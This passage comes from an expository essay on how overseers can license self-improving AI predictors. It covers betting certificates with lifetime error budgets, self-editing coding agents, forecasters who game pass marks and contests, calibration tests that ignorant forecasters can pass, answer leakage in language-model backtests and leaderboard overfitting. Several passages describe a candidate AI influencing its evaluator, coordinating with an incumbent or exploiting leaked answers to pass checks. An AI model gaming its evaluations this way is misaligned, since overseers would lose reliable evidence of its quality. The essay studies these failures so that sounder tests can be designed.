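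The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now operates a licensing regime along these lines, in which it in effect approves a licensing rule and the manufacturer applies it. Until 2019 it had approved only "locked" algorithms, which could not change without another review. That year it proposed letting manufacturers specify in advance the changes they expected to make and how they would check them. It did not say what a good checking procedure would be, and Feng and colleagues tried to fill that gap. Congress gave the agency explicit authority over such plans in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A manufacturer's predetermined change control plan describes the intended modifications, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer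 can make those changes without a new submission.

The 2022 law also closes one route to bio-creep. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device, and the law requires comparing them with the older device as the FDA authorised it, without any changes made later under a plan. Within a single plan, the risk of creep depends on which earlier versions the protocol uses for comparison.

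### The betting certificate

Wu and colleagues want a stronger guarantee than BAC offers. In the September 2026 version of their paper, the probability that the Statistical Gödel Machine ever accepts a change that is not an improvement stays below a chosen level δ, such as 5 per cent. The machine needs what they call a certificate instead of the proof that Schmidhuber's machine needed, and one way to get a certificate is by betting.

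An imaginary gambler bets that the candidate will beat the incumbent. She starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of her wealth on each test event. If the candidate's lead on that event is X, a number between −1 and 1, her wealth is multiplied by 1 + λX. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the expected value of X is zero or less, so on average her wealth cannot grow, whatever fraction she stakes. She might still be lucky, but the probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by an inequality due to the mathematician Jean Ville. If her wealth reaches 40, either the candidate is better or something has happened that had at most a 2.5 per cent chance. Because the inequality covers her whole run of bets, the overseers can look at the results as often as they like and stop as soon as she reaches the target, which an ordinary significance test does not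 allow. The best λ depends on the size of the candidate's lead, which nobody knows beforehand, so Wu and colleagues let the gambler divide her starting wealth among several fixed values of λ.

The certificate controls the risk of one test, and an error budget controls the total. At attempt k, the machine accepts the candidate only if the wealth reaches 1/α_k, where

α_k = δ/[k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), these allowances add up to at most δ, however many attempts there are. If δ is 0.05, the gambler must reach a wealth of 40 at the first attempt, 120 at the second and 2,200 at the tenth. Failed attempts count, and the machine must reserve each allowance before it sees any test results. Otherwise it could abandon an unpromising test and start again with a fresh budget.

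The guarantee can require a lot of data. If the candidate assigns a probability of 0.9, the incumbent assigns 0.8 and the true probability is 0.9, the wealth of a gambler who always stakes half of it grows by about 0.45 per cent per event in the long run. She needs about 820 events to pass the first attempt and 1,700 to pass the tenth. Her money would not quite double over 144 events, the number that puts the candidate's lead two standard errors above zero.

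Wu and colleagues tested the method on a small numerical problem where they could calculate the exact value of every change. The machine chose how finely to divide an interval when approximating an integral, and its score was the share of 36 integrals it approximated to within a given tolerance. Each of 2,000 runs had 40 rounds of proposals. One policy accepted any candidate that did better on eight sampled tasks, while the others used this comparison only as a preliminary screen. The results below are for a tolerance of 0.001.

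| Policy | Runs with a non-improving change | Final share solved | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 0 | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Certificate with lifetime budget | 0 | 77.66% | 2,848 |

The certificate prevented the errors but used about 8.9 times the resources of screening, and the final share solved rose by less than two percentage points. Testing each candidate at the 5 per cent level, with no lifetime budget, did equally well with fewer resources. No errors in 2,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2 per cent. At the stricter tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone also made no errors and reached the same final score. The experiment is therefore good evidence for testing candidates properly, but it doesn't provide any evidence that a lifetime budget is worth having.

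In a second set of simulations, with artificial gains and losses, the lifetime budget did reduce errors. Under the budget, 0.15 to 0.20 per cent of runs included a non-improving change, compared with 3.35 to 3.95 per cent under separate tests. Almost all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and it also rejected more useful changes. Where the largest available gain was 0.10, it accepted about 0.3 improvements per run, compared with 1.3 under separate tests, and its final score was about a quarter as high. Overseers who can easily reverse a replacement might reasonably prefer separate tests. A strict budget makes more sense if a single harmful replacement could do serious damage.

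Wu and colleagues also ran the whole cycle on an image classifier trained on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. In each of two rounds, they trained three new versions at different learning rates and put forward the most promising one as the candidate. This run used the same schedule of allowances, but with a conventional test on a fixed sample of 25,000 image draws instead of the betting certificate. In the first round, the candidate alone was right on 3,941 draws and the incumbent alone on 954, so the machine installed the candidate. In the second round, the candidate had scored 0.4 percentage points higher in development, but the counts were 401 and 405, so the machine rejected it. On 12,804 images not used in these decisions, the original model classified 65.36 per cent correctly, the accepted one 77.35 per cent and the rejected one 77.39 per cent. The second candidate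 was harmless, but there was no good evidence that it was better. One acceptance and one rejection show that the procedure can be carried out, but they provide very little evidence about its error rate over a long series. Both experiments counted only right and wrong answers, so neither graded probability forecasts.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that budget accounting cannot repair a wrong objective, contaminated test data or an altered evaluator. They also prove that if the evidence at each attempt has limited strength, in a precise sense, a machine with a lifetime budget of this kind will accept only finitely many changes, even if good candidates keep arriving. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that rewrite their prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. They find that the resources needed for verification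 and evaluation limit how good such an agent can reliably become.

Another successor to the Statistical Gödel Machine, Biswa Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), combines a similar error budget with a larger system for improving coding agents. On 52 programming tasks, the added machinery raised the number solved from 29 to 34 with one language model and from 24 to 28 with another. Each result comes from a single run, and the paper leaves the variation between runs for later work. The evidence is thin by the error budget's standard. Even if the first model gained five tasks and lost none, the probability of five wins out of five by chance is 1 in 32, or about 3.1 per cent, which would narrowly fail a first attempt at the 2.5 per cent level.

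### Scores and descendants

If an agent produces its own successors, the version with the best score today may not be the best one to build on. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system of coding agents that edit their own code, favours agents with higher benchmark scores as parents of new agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, compared each agent's score with the best result any of its descendants later achieved. Across two sets of programming tasks, the correlations for the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system were between 0.27 and 0.44.

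Their own system scores a potential parent by the pooled results of its whole lineage, and its correlations were between 0.51 and 0.87. It also found slightly better agents. Starting from an agent that solved 40 per cent of 60 tasks, it reached 56.7 per cent, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3 per cent, a difference of two tasks. The new system used less than half the computing time.

The objection is strong against a rule that uses one score to decide both which predictor should supply today's forecasts and which should be the starting point for further development. The first decision depends on how accurate the predictors are today, which a paired comparison measures. The certificate does not address the second, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Overseers can install the more accurate predictor and still archive a less accurate one whose descendants look promising. An agent that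 has to overwrite itself with each change can't do this, so a long series of certified improvements could leave it with a predictor it can't improve further.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* that a fixed benchmark may stop being a valid measure as the agents improve, and they propose letting the evaluators evolve along with the agents. But the lifetime guarantee depends on a fixed test. A certificate earned under one evaluator does not carry over to the next, and a candidate that can influence its evaluator may be able to raise its score more easily that way than by becoming more accurate.

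### Unlimited capacity

Another objection concerns how flexible the candidates may become. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) measures flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. A family with a high VC dimension can fit almost any data, including noise. In the paper's example, a learner separates two classes using a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this seems useful. The data at hand may seem to justify each increase, but if the degree has no upper limit, the family of models the learner could reach has an infinite VC dimension.

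Their main theorem is that a fixed amount of data is enough for a self-modifying learner to get close to the best model it can reach, whatever distribution the data come from, if and only if the set of all models it could reach has bounded VC dimension. To preserve this guarantee, they propose a rule with two gates. The candidate must belong to a family, chosen in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K, and its error rate on n validation examples must be at least 2ε + τ lower than the incumbent's. Here ε is a margin for sampling error, roughly √(K/n), and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least τ. If the error rate starts at 0.30 and the best possible is 0.10, a τ of 0.01 allows at most 20 changes.

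The theorem concerns a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution, and a model can still learn without that guarantee. Wang, Dorchen and Jin accept that large neural networks often generalise far better than such worst-case bounds suggest. Their rule would also be very restrictive in practice. The ImageNet-100 classifier has millions of adjustable weights, so if its capacity K is of that order, √(K/n) is well above 1 for 25,000 test draws. No candidate could beat the incumbent by that margin, since error rates lie between 0 and 1. Yet the paired test justifiably accepted a candidate on the same number of draws.

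The two tests differ because the margin ε has to cover every model in the family at once, which allows overseers to reuse one validation set for many candidates. A paired test on fresh outcomes compares only two frozen predictors, and its error rate does not depend on how flexible either one is. A candidate that has only memorised its training data gains no advantage on events it has not seen. Unlimited capacity therefore doesn't undermine the licensing step as long as the outcomes are fresh, though it may well reduce the number of candidates good enough to license.

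## Pass marks, contests and tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Testing on fresh outcomes does not stop a forecaster, or a developer who trains a model to win approval, from choosing forecasts to suit the licensing rule. A proper score is guaranteed to reward honest forecasts only when the forecaster wants a high expected score. The guarantee still holds if she receives a fixed sum plus a fixed amount per point, because her expected payment then rises linearly with her expected score. But she gets a licence only if her score is good enough, so her best report is the one most likely to pass.

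### Pass marks

In an invented example, a forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 0.7, and she will get a licence if her Brier loss on it is at most 0.05. Reporting 0.7 gives her a loss of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so she fails either way. Reporting 0.8 gives her a loss of 0.04 if the event happens, so by her own estimate she has a 70 per cent chance of passing. Any report above about 0.78, including complete certainty, gives her the same chance.

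Averaging over many questions weakens the effect. Suppose the forecaster believes that each of 100 independent events has a probability of 0.7, and her average loss must not exceed the pass mark. If she reports honestly, her expected loss is 0.21. The table compares her chance of passing if she is honest with her best chance if she reports some other number every time, both calculated from her own probabilities.

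| Pass mark | Chance of passing with 0.7 | Best single report | Chance of passing with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.2% | 0.80 | 1.6% |
| 0.20 | 30% | 0.72 | 30% |
| 0.24 | 94.7% | 0.60 | 98.8% |

A forecaster can improve her chance of passing by exaggerating if the mark is strict, or by being too cautious if it is lenient. Her best single report is the p for which p(1 − p) equals the pass mark, so her belief only determines which side of 0.5 she reports. But the advantage over honesty is at most a few percentage points here, and it shrinks as the record grows. Over a long record her average loss will be close to its expected value, which no dishonest report can lower, so misreporting will rarely help her unless honesty would put her close to the mark.

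The effect remains when there are few questions, or when many questions depend on the same thing. If all 100 questions have the same answer because they depend on one event, such as a recession that would bankrupt all 100 firms asked about, the average loss is the loss on one question. With a pass mark of 0.05, the honest forecaster again never passes and the exaggerator passes 70 per cent of the time.

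### Contests

The simple licensing rule, which installs whichever predictor has the better average, is a contest with two entrants. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event. A forecaster believes the event has a probability of 0.8, and her rival reports 0.9. If she reports 0.8, she wins only if the event does not happen, so she thinks her chance of winning is 0.2. If she reports anything above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, so she thinks her chance is 0.8.

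In a contest with many entrants, exaggerators can win without knowing anything. Suppose, in another invented example, that the events are 20 fair coin tosses. One entrant gives 0.5 every time and has a loss of 0.25. Ten others guess each toss at random and give their guess a probability of 0.7. Each guesser has a higher expected loss, 0.29, but has about a 13 per cent chance of guessing at least 13 tosses correctly, which is enough to beat the honest entrant. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 76 per cent.

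Every year the data science platform Kaggle runs a contest to predict the games of the main American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who created the winning model in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, and had then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues point out that this also takes effort that could have gone into forecasting. Lichtendahl and colleagues found in 2013 that, under one model of what forecasters know, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. But that benefit doesn't apply to a licensing rule, which installs one predictor instead of averaging several.

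Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly best. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must do equally well. Their solution is a lottery. With n entrants, each starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and her chance then changes according to how her score compares with the average of the others':

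chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n)(own score − average score of the others).

The score, for example 1 minus the Brier loss, must come from a strictly proper rule and lie between 0 and 1. An entrant cannot affect the other scores, and her chance of winning rises linearly with her own score, so she again does best by reporting honestly. In the example with the rival at 0.9, she expects a 50.5 per cent chance of winning if she honestly reports 0.8 and about 49.4 per cent if she reports 0.95. The logarithmic rule does not qualify because its losses have no upper limit, and under mild conditions no contest that ranks forecasters by it can make honest reporting the best strategy.

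The lottery nearly always gives the better forecaster only a small advantage. Witkowski and colleagues show that, for a single event and two entrants, no mechanism of a broad type that makes honesty the best strategy favours the more accurate entrant more strongly. For many events, they suggest holding a separate lottery on each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, and the forecasters treat them as independent, honesty remains strictly best and the most accurate entrant almost certainly wins when there are enough events. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) shows that the number of events required grows only in proportion to the number of entrants, rather than with the square of that number as in the earlier proof.

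Even with only two entrants, the lotteries may need too many events to be practical for licensing. A candidate with an expected lead of 0.01 per event wins each lottery with an average probability of 0.505. It would take about 40,000 events for its lead in wins to reach two standard errors above zero, compared with 144 for the paired scores in the previous section's example. Overseers with a few hundred outcomes would do better to accept some exaggeration and compare the scores directly. The betting certificate's limit on errors holds however the candidate chose its forecasts, so a candidate that passes by exaggerating is still very probably better than the incumbent, though its forecasts may be worse than those it could have given.

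### Testing one forecaster alone

A fixed pass mark can also fail a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a loss of 0.25 on every toss and will never meet a mark of 0.20, although no forecaster could do better without influence or luck. Theorists have therefore looked for a test that anyone who knows the true probabilities will very probably pass, whatever those probabilities are. Calibration seems a natural choice. It requires that rain falls on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance, and likewise for every other forecast probability. The usual measure of miscalibration is the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition, which tends to zero for a forecaster who uses the true probabilities.

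In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also pass a calibration test. By choosing her forecasts partly at random, she can bring her miscalibration as close to zero as she likes, with a probability as close to 1 as she likes, on every possible sequence of wet and dry days. That probability comes entirely from her own random choices. The result depends on this randomness, because a predictable forecaster's reliability penalty would be at least 0.25 if it rained whenever her forecast was below 0.5 and stayed dry otherwise.

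Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, explain the result as a game. Nature picks the weather, perhaps at random, and the forecaster tries to keep her miscalibration low. If she knew the probabilities Nature was using, she could report them, rounded to the nearest permitted forecast, and be nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem of game theory then applies: if she has a good reply to every strategy of Nature's that she might be told about, she also has a single randomised strategy that does about as well against all of them without being told. (A related method, defensive forecasting, chooses forecasts so that a given betting strategy cannot profit from them.)

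Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, consider a weaker test that a forecaster can pass without using randomness. It requires only that the average forecast match the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster starts with 0.5. On each later day, she forecasts 1 if her forecasts so far add up to less than the number of wet days so far, and 0 if they add up to more. The two totals always differ by exactly one half, so after 100 days her average forecast is within 0.005 of the frequency of rain, whatever the weather was.

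A stricter test might check calibration separately on Mondays, after two wet days, or on any other subset of days. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can pass every check on any countable list of this kind, which could include all the checks a computer program can carry out. Sandroni also proved a more general result that year. Suppose a test uses only the forecasts and the outcomes and ends after a fixed number of periods. Suppose also that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who doesn't know the true probabilities can use a randomised strategy that also passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes.

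Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no deadline, which can reject a forecaster at any time, provided that each rejection depends only on the outcomes and forecasts so far. An ignorant forecaster can pass any such test with a probability as close to 1 − ε as she likes. Raising the penalty for failure does not screen out ignorant forecasters. If a contract with such a penalty is attractive enough for every informed forecaster to accept, an ignorant one will accept it too, even if she judges it by the worst that could happen to her.

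To pass, an ignorant forecaster must know the test, or at least the odds with which the tester will choose among several tests, because she cannot prepare for all of them at once. The tester must also treat nearly any pattern of probabilities as possible. Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem still holds if everyone knows that the daily chance of rain lies between, say, 0.2 and 0.8, but it fails if everyone knows that the chance is never near 0.5.

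### Whole theories and limited computers

Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg found a way around these results in 2006. Their tests require the forecaster to state at the start what she would forecast each day after every possible history. The tester can then use her forecasts for histories that never occurred. Dekel and Feinberg proved that such a test can pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and still fail ignorant ones, but their proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, an unprovable assumption about infinite sets. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test without that assumption in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009).

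The tests that fall under this exception are a long way from practical use, though they might seem well suited to machines. A weather forecaster usually announces one forecast at a time, but a frozen predictor is a program that overseers can run on any history they like. Even so, an ignorant forecaster can postpone rejection for any number of periods fixed in advance, and Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, describe these tests as computationally infeasible in a variety of ways.

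Fortnow and Vohra consider instead how much computation the ignorant forecaster needs. In one of their tests, the sequence of outcomes may encode a large number followed by its prime factors. A forecaster fails only if it does and, given the number, she assigned a probability below ε to the factors that appeared. An informed forecaster will seldom fail, because outcomes she considers that unlikely seldom happen. But an ignorant forecaster must pass on every sequence, so she has to give the right factors a probability of at least ε for every number. Anyone could then factor a number by sampling from her forecasts about 1/ε times. Much of modern cryptography depends on the belief that no ordinary computer can factor large numbers quickly. Another test in the same paper would require her to solve problems that experts believe are even harder.

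Sandroni's theorem guarantees that a cheating strategy exists, but not that anyone could carry it out. That limit offers little protection to overseers who rely on calibration, because *Expressible inspections* (2013) reports that researchers have found a reasonably fast algorithm for manipulating every calibration test.

### Testing two forecasters together

The theorems about ignorant forecasters all concern a forecaster tested alone, whereas a licensing rule compares two. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that comparing forecasters can reverse the result. Suppose, in an invented example, that every day Nature secretly picks one of two coins, with a 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of heads, and tosses it. A forecaster who always gives 0.5 is reporting the correct probability for someone who cannot see which coin was picked, so a test that passes anyone who reports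 correct probabilities must pass her. Her Brier loss, however, is 0.25, against 0.09 for a forecaster who sees the coin and gives 0.9 or 0.1. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain that, for a single expert, any lottery over probability distributions amounts to one distribution that she can report, but this is no longer so when a second expert knows the result of the lottery.

Their test multiplies together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened and picks the forecaster with the higher product, which is equivalent to comparing total logarithmic scores. If one forecaster reports the true probabilities, the other's product divided by hers has an expected value of 1 after any number of events. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. If the true probability is always 0.7 and the ignorant forecaster always gives 0.5,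 the informed forecaster's product is typically about 3,700 times as large after 100 events. An ignorant forecaster is unlikely to win unless her forecasts are close to the truth in all but a limited number of periods, and that limit doesn't depend on her strategy.

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, extend the calibration test instead. Their cross-calibration test sorts days by the forecasts of both experts together. On the days when one gives a 40 per cent chance of rising unemployment and the other gives 30 per cent, the frequency cannot match both, so if they keep disagreeing in this way at least one must fail. An informed forecaster passes with probability 1 whatever the others do. An uninformed one fails with probability 1 under all but a small set of true distributions. ("Small" here is a topological notion, because there is no natural way to give every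 possible distribution an equal weight.)

Both results assume that one of the forecasters knows the true probabilities, which is rarely true when overseers compare an incumbent with a candidate. If neither does, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test still produces a winner, which may be ignorant. Feinberg and Stewart's stricter test is designed for this situation. Two ignorant forecasters can both pass it only on a small set of sequences, though it sometimes fails an informed forecaster. It also requires the forecasters to randomise independently. If they can coordinate, they can both pass, which is a worry when the incumbent and the candidate share training data or a developer.

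Stewart showed that a tester with prior beliefs about the process can generally tell informed from ignorant forecasters without an outside expert, if she accepts what she believes is a small chance of failing an informed one. The test compares the forecaster's probabilities with those implied by the tester's prior beliefs. In a licensing decision, an incumbent's forecasts can serve as much the same kind of benchmark. A calibrated but uninformative candidate will then lose to any incumbent with useful information, though it may beat one that is badly overconfident.

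Feinberg and Stewart's model leaves out performative forecasts, because the true probabilities depend on past outcomes but not on anyone's forecasts. In each period, the experts announce their forecasts simultaneously and see each other's forecasts and the outcome only at the end. A candidate that saw the incumbent's forecast first could copy it and do exactly as well, and one that saw the outcome first could beat even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities.

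## Leaked answers and records the predictor helps to write

Language models have often seen the outcomes they are asked to forecast, because developers usually test them on events that have already happened. Testers can instead ask both predictors about future events, but the outcomes may not be known for months or years. A backtest avoids this delay. The tester picks a past date, has the model forecast later events as if from that date, and scores the forecasts at once. The score is informative only if the model has no information from after that date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways such information can reach the model.

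### Leaks in backtests

A model's training data may describe the event. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date at which the model's knowledge is supposed to end, and testers usually keep to questions settled after it. Paleka and colleagues warn that the cutoff is a guide for users and not a guarantee. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for its August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the model normally denied knowing of any meeting that year between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of their meeting that month. (It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October.)

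Many forecasting systems also search the web, and testers limit the search to pages dated before the chosen day. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this safeguard on 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Despite the date filter, Google returned at least one page that revealed the answer for 41 per cent of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55 per cent. Site owners update old pages without changing the date, and old articles may have sidebars of recent headlines. One article from 2016 appeared next to a report of a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which settled a question opened in 2021.

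El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, forecast 93 questions for which the search had revealed the answer, using different sets of pages. Its average Brier loss was 0.242 with leak-free pages, about the same as with no search, and 0.108 with pages that contained strong hints or the answer. A forecast of 0.5 on every question would have scored 0.25, so nearly all the apparent skill came from the leaks. The effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions, because many of them would have no pages with leaks.

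Better filters help. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four layers of defence: a date filter, a language model that checks the content of each result, date limits on the system's other tools, and a block on the websites used to settle the questions. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) presents a system that checks each claim in a model's reasoning and makes the model answer again without any later information. But filters cannot easily correct the order of search results, which may reflect what became important afterwards. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently in the results.

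The choice of questions can also give away the answers. Suppose a backtest in 2025 included a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knew the date of the test could work out that the answer was no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes by 2025. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10 per cent in one by Tao and colleagues, needed no forecasting for similar reasons. Questions written afterwards from news reports are also biased, because journalists mostly report things that happened. On yes-or-no questions that Dai and colleagues generated this way, even weak classifiers could be right more than 80 per cent of the time.

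Paired comparison removes differences in difficulty but not leaks. The candidate is usually the newer model, so its training data may cover outcomes that the incumbent could not have seen. Even a faint memory of them helps a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, suppose that a leak moves the leak-free forecast a fraction w of the way to the true answer. The error shrinks to 1 − w times its original size, so a Brier loss of b falls to (1 − w)²b, a reduction of w(2 − w)b. If w is one half, the loss falls by 75 per cent.

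In an invented example, the candidate and the incumbent would both forecast 0.5 for every coin toss in a series if no answers leaked. A leak moves the candidate's forecasts a tenth of the way to the answers, to 0.55 or 0.45. The candidate's loss is then 0.2025 and the incumbent's is 0.25. This lead of 0.0475 is almost five times the genuine lead of 0.01 in the earlier example of paired comparison.

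Testers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff, but Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none of the answers should have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Scores can fall this way without leakage, because training data is more informative about the weeks after the cutoff than about the following year, but memorised answers produce the same pattern. Zhang and Stadie prove that, without outside information, a backtest of any size is compatible with any amount of leakage, from none to the point where the model's forecasts would all have been completely wrong without leaked answers.

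They suggest using two kinds of outside information. One is the cutoff date, if it is accurate. Real forecasting ability should change gradually over time, but memorised answers stop at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in performance there indicates leakage. The other is a comparable model that cannot have seen the answers, whose scores show how much of the difference is due to recency. To test these methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same documents, except that one copy's documents stated how 988 forecasting questions had turned out. One document about a question lowered the Brier loss on it by about 0.01 on average, and 64 documents lowered it by 0.063. The effect was largest on the questions that the other copy got most wrong.

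Among current models, the tests showed a clear sign of leakage only in GPT-5.5. Its advantage over forecasts that related models had made in real time fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. The tests on other models showed nothing significant, but they could easily have missed leaks smaller than about 0.05, and in some cases 0.10. A real improvement over a good incumbent may be much smaller than that, so a candidate could pass these tests even if its whole lead came from leaked answers.

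### Live benchmarks

These leaks cannot occur if nobody knows the answers when the predictors make their forecasts. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions about the future. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the institute generates the rest from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. In the benchmark's first results, expert human forecasters clearly outperformed the best language model.

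Language models have tended to look weaker in live tests than in backtests. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, several papers had claimed, based on backtests, that language models could beat top human forecasters. Yet in Metaculus's live contests, a team of professionals beat a team of the best bots by a statistically significant margin in three of the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The tests involved different questions and systems, so leakage may not explain the whole contrast. The gap has since nearly closed. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, and that this lead was far from statistically significant.

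ForecastBench shows a similar trend. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to adjust for difficulty to compare forecasts on different questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting services, objects in *Not So Fast* to using the 2024 forecasts as a baseline. A respondent in the firm's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with enough entries, some system will eventually beat the superforecasters' score by chance.

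A live benchmark can still leak other people's forecasts. For questions taken from markets, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and they can copy it. Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculates what an entrant would score by submitting the price unchanged. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and an uninformed guess scores 50, according to Epoch AI.

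| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, who also saw the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system, the highest-ranked | 76.6 |

Dominus found that 442 of 527 entrants did significantly worse than the market. After a correction for testing so many entrants, none did significantly better. Paleka and colleagues recommend scoring forecasters on their advantage over the human crowd, so that copying the crowd scores zero. In a paired comparison, copying the crowd also gives no advantage if the incumbent is as good as the crowd. If the incumbent is worse, a candidate may beat it just by copying market prices that the incumbent can't see.

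### Reusing a test set

Once a developer has seen one candidate's score, the same outcomes are no longer a fresh test for the next candidate. Suppose the developer submits 0.5 on every question, then changes one forecast to 1 and resubmits. The total Brier loss falls by 0.25 if that event happened and rises by 0.75 if it did not. The developer can learn the other answers in the same way, one per submission.

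Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed in 2015 that a developer can also climb a leaderboard by combining random guesses. In an invented example, a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are as random as coin tosses. The developer submits 101 lists of random guesses, flips every answer in each list that scores below half, and then takes the majority answer to each question. The combined list will be right on about 60 per cent of the test questions but only half of new ones. Developers who keep and combine whatever scores well may inflate their scores in a similar way without meaning to.

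Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits how much a developer can learn from the scores. The organiser announces a new score only if a submission beats the best announced score by more than a fixed step, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of that step. If the best announced error rate is 0.25 and the step is 0.01, a submission with an error rate of 0.245 gets the reply "0.25", and one with 0.237 gets "0.24". The announced error rate can fall at most 100 times, so most replies repeat the last one. Blum and Hardt prove that the best announced score stays close to the true one, with an error that grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

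Overseers can reveal even less under a licensing rule if they announce only their decisions. If they test 100 candidates and install at most five, there are about 79 million possible sequences of decisions, compared with about 10³⁰ without that limit. The fewer the possible sequences, the less a developer can tailor later candidates to the test.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues designed the reusable holdout, also published in 2015, for developers who need more detailed feedback. The developer can examine the training data freely, but only an algorithm can access the reserved test data, or holdout. When the developer proposes a model, the algorithm calculates its score on both sets. If the scores agree to within a threshold, the algorithm returns the training score, which the developer could have calculated anyway. If they disagree, the model has probably overfitted the training data, and the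 algorithm returns the holdout score with some random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single test example has much effect on the replies. The algorithm can report only a limited number of disagreements before the overseers need new test data.

In one of their demonstrations, the labels were random, so no model could be right more than half the time on new data. After repeated use, an ordinary holdout showed accuracy above 60 per cent, while the reusable holdout correctly showed about 50 per cent. Overfitting seems to be less of a problem in real contests. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of serious overfitting to the test data. An agent that automatically tries hundreds of edits on a few dozen tasks is at greater risk of overfitting, because the advantage from combining random guesses grows with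 the number of submissions per question.

### Weather models and their own analyses

A predictor can get a better score if the record of an event moves closer to the predictor's forecasts, even if no answers leaked and the forecasts had no effect on the event. This happens when bettors interfere with how a question is settled.

Weather services face this problem even though no one means to cheat. A weather model needs a complete picture of the atmosphere to start from, but observations leave gaps, especially over the oceans. The services therefore combine the observations with the model's own latest short-range forecast and call the result an analysis. Because an analysis covers every point on the map, it is also a convenient record for checking earlier forecasts, but it shares some of the model's errors.

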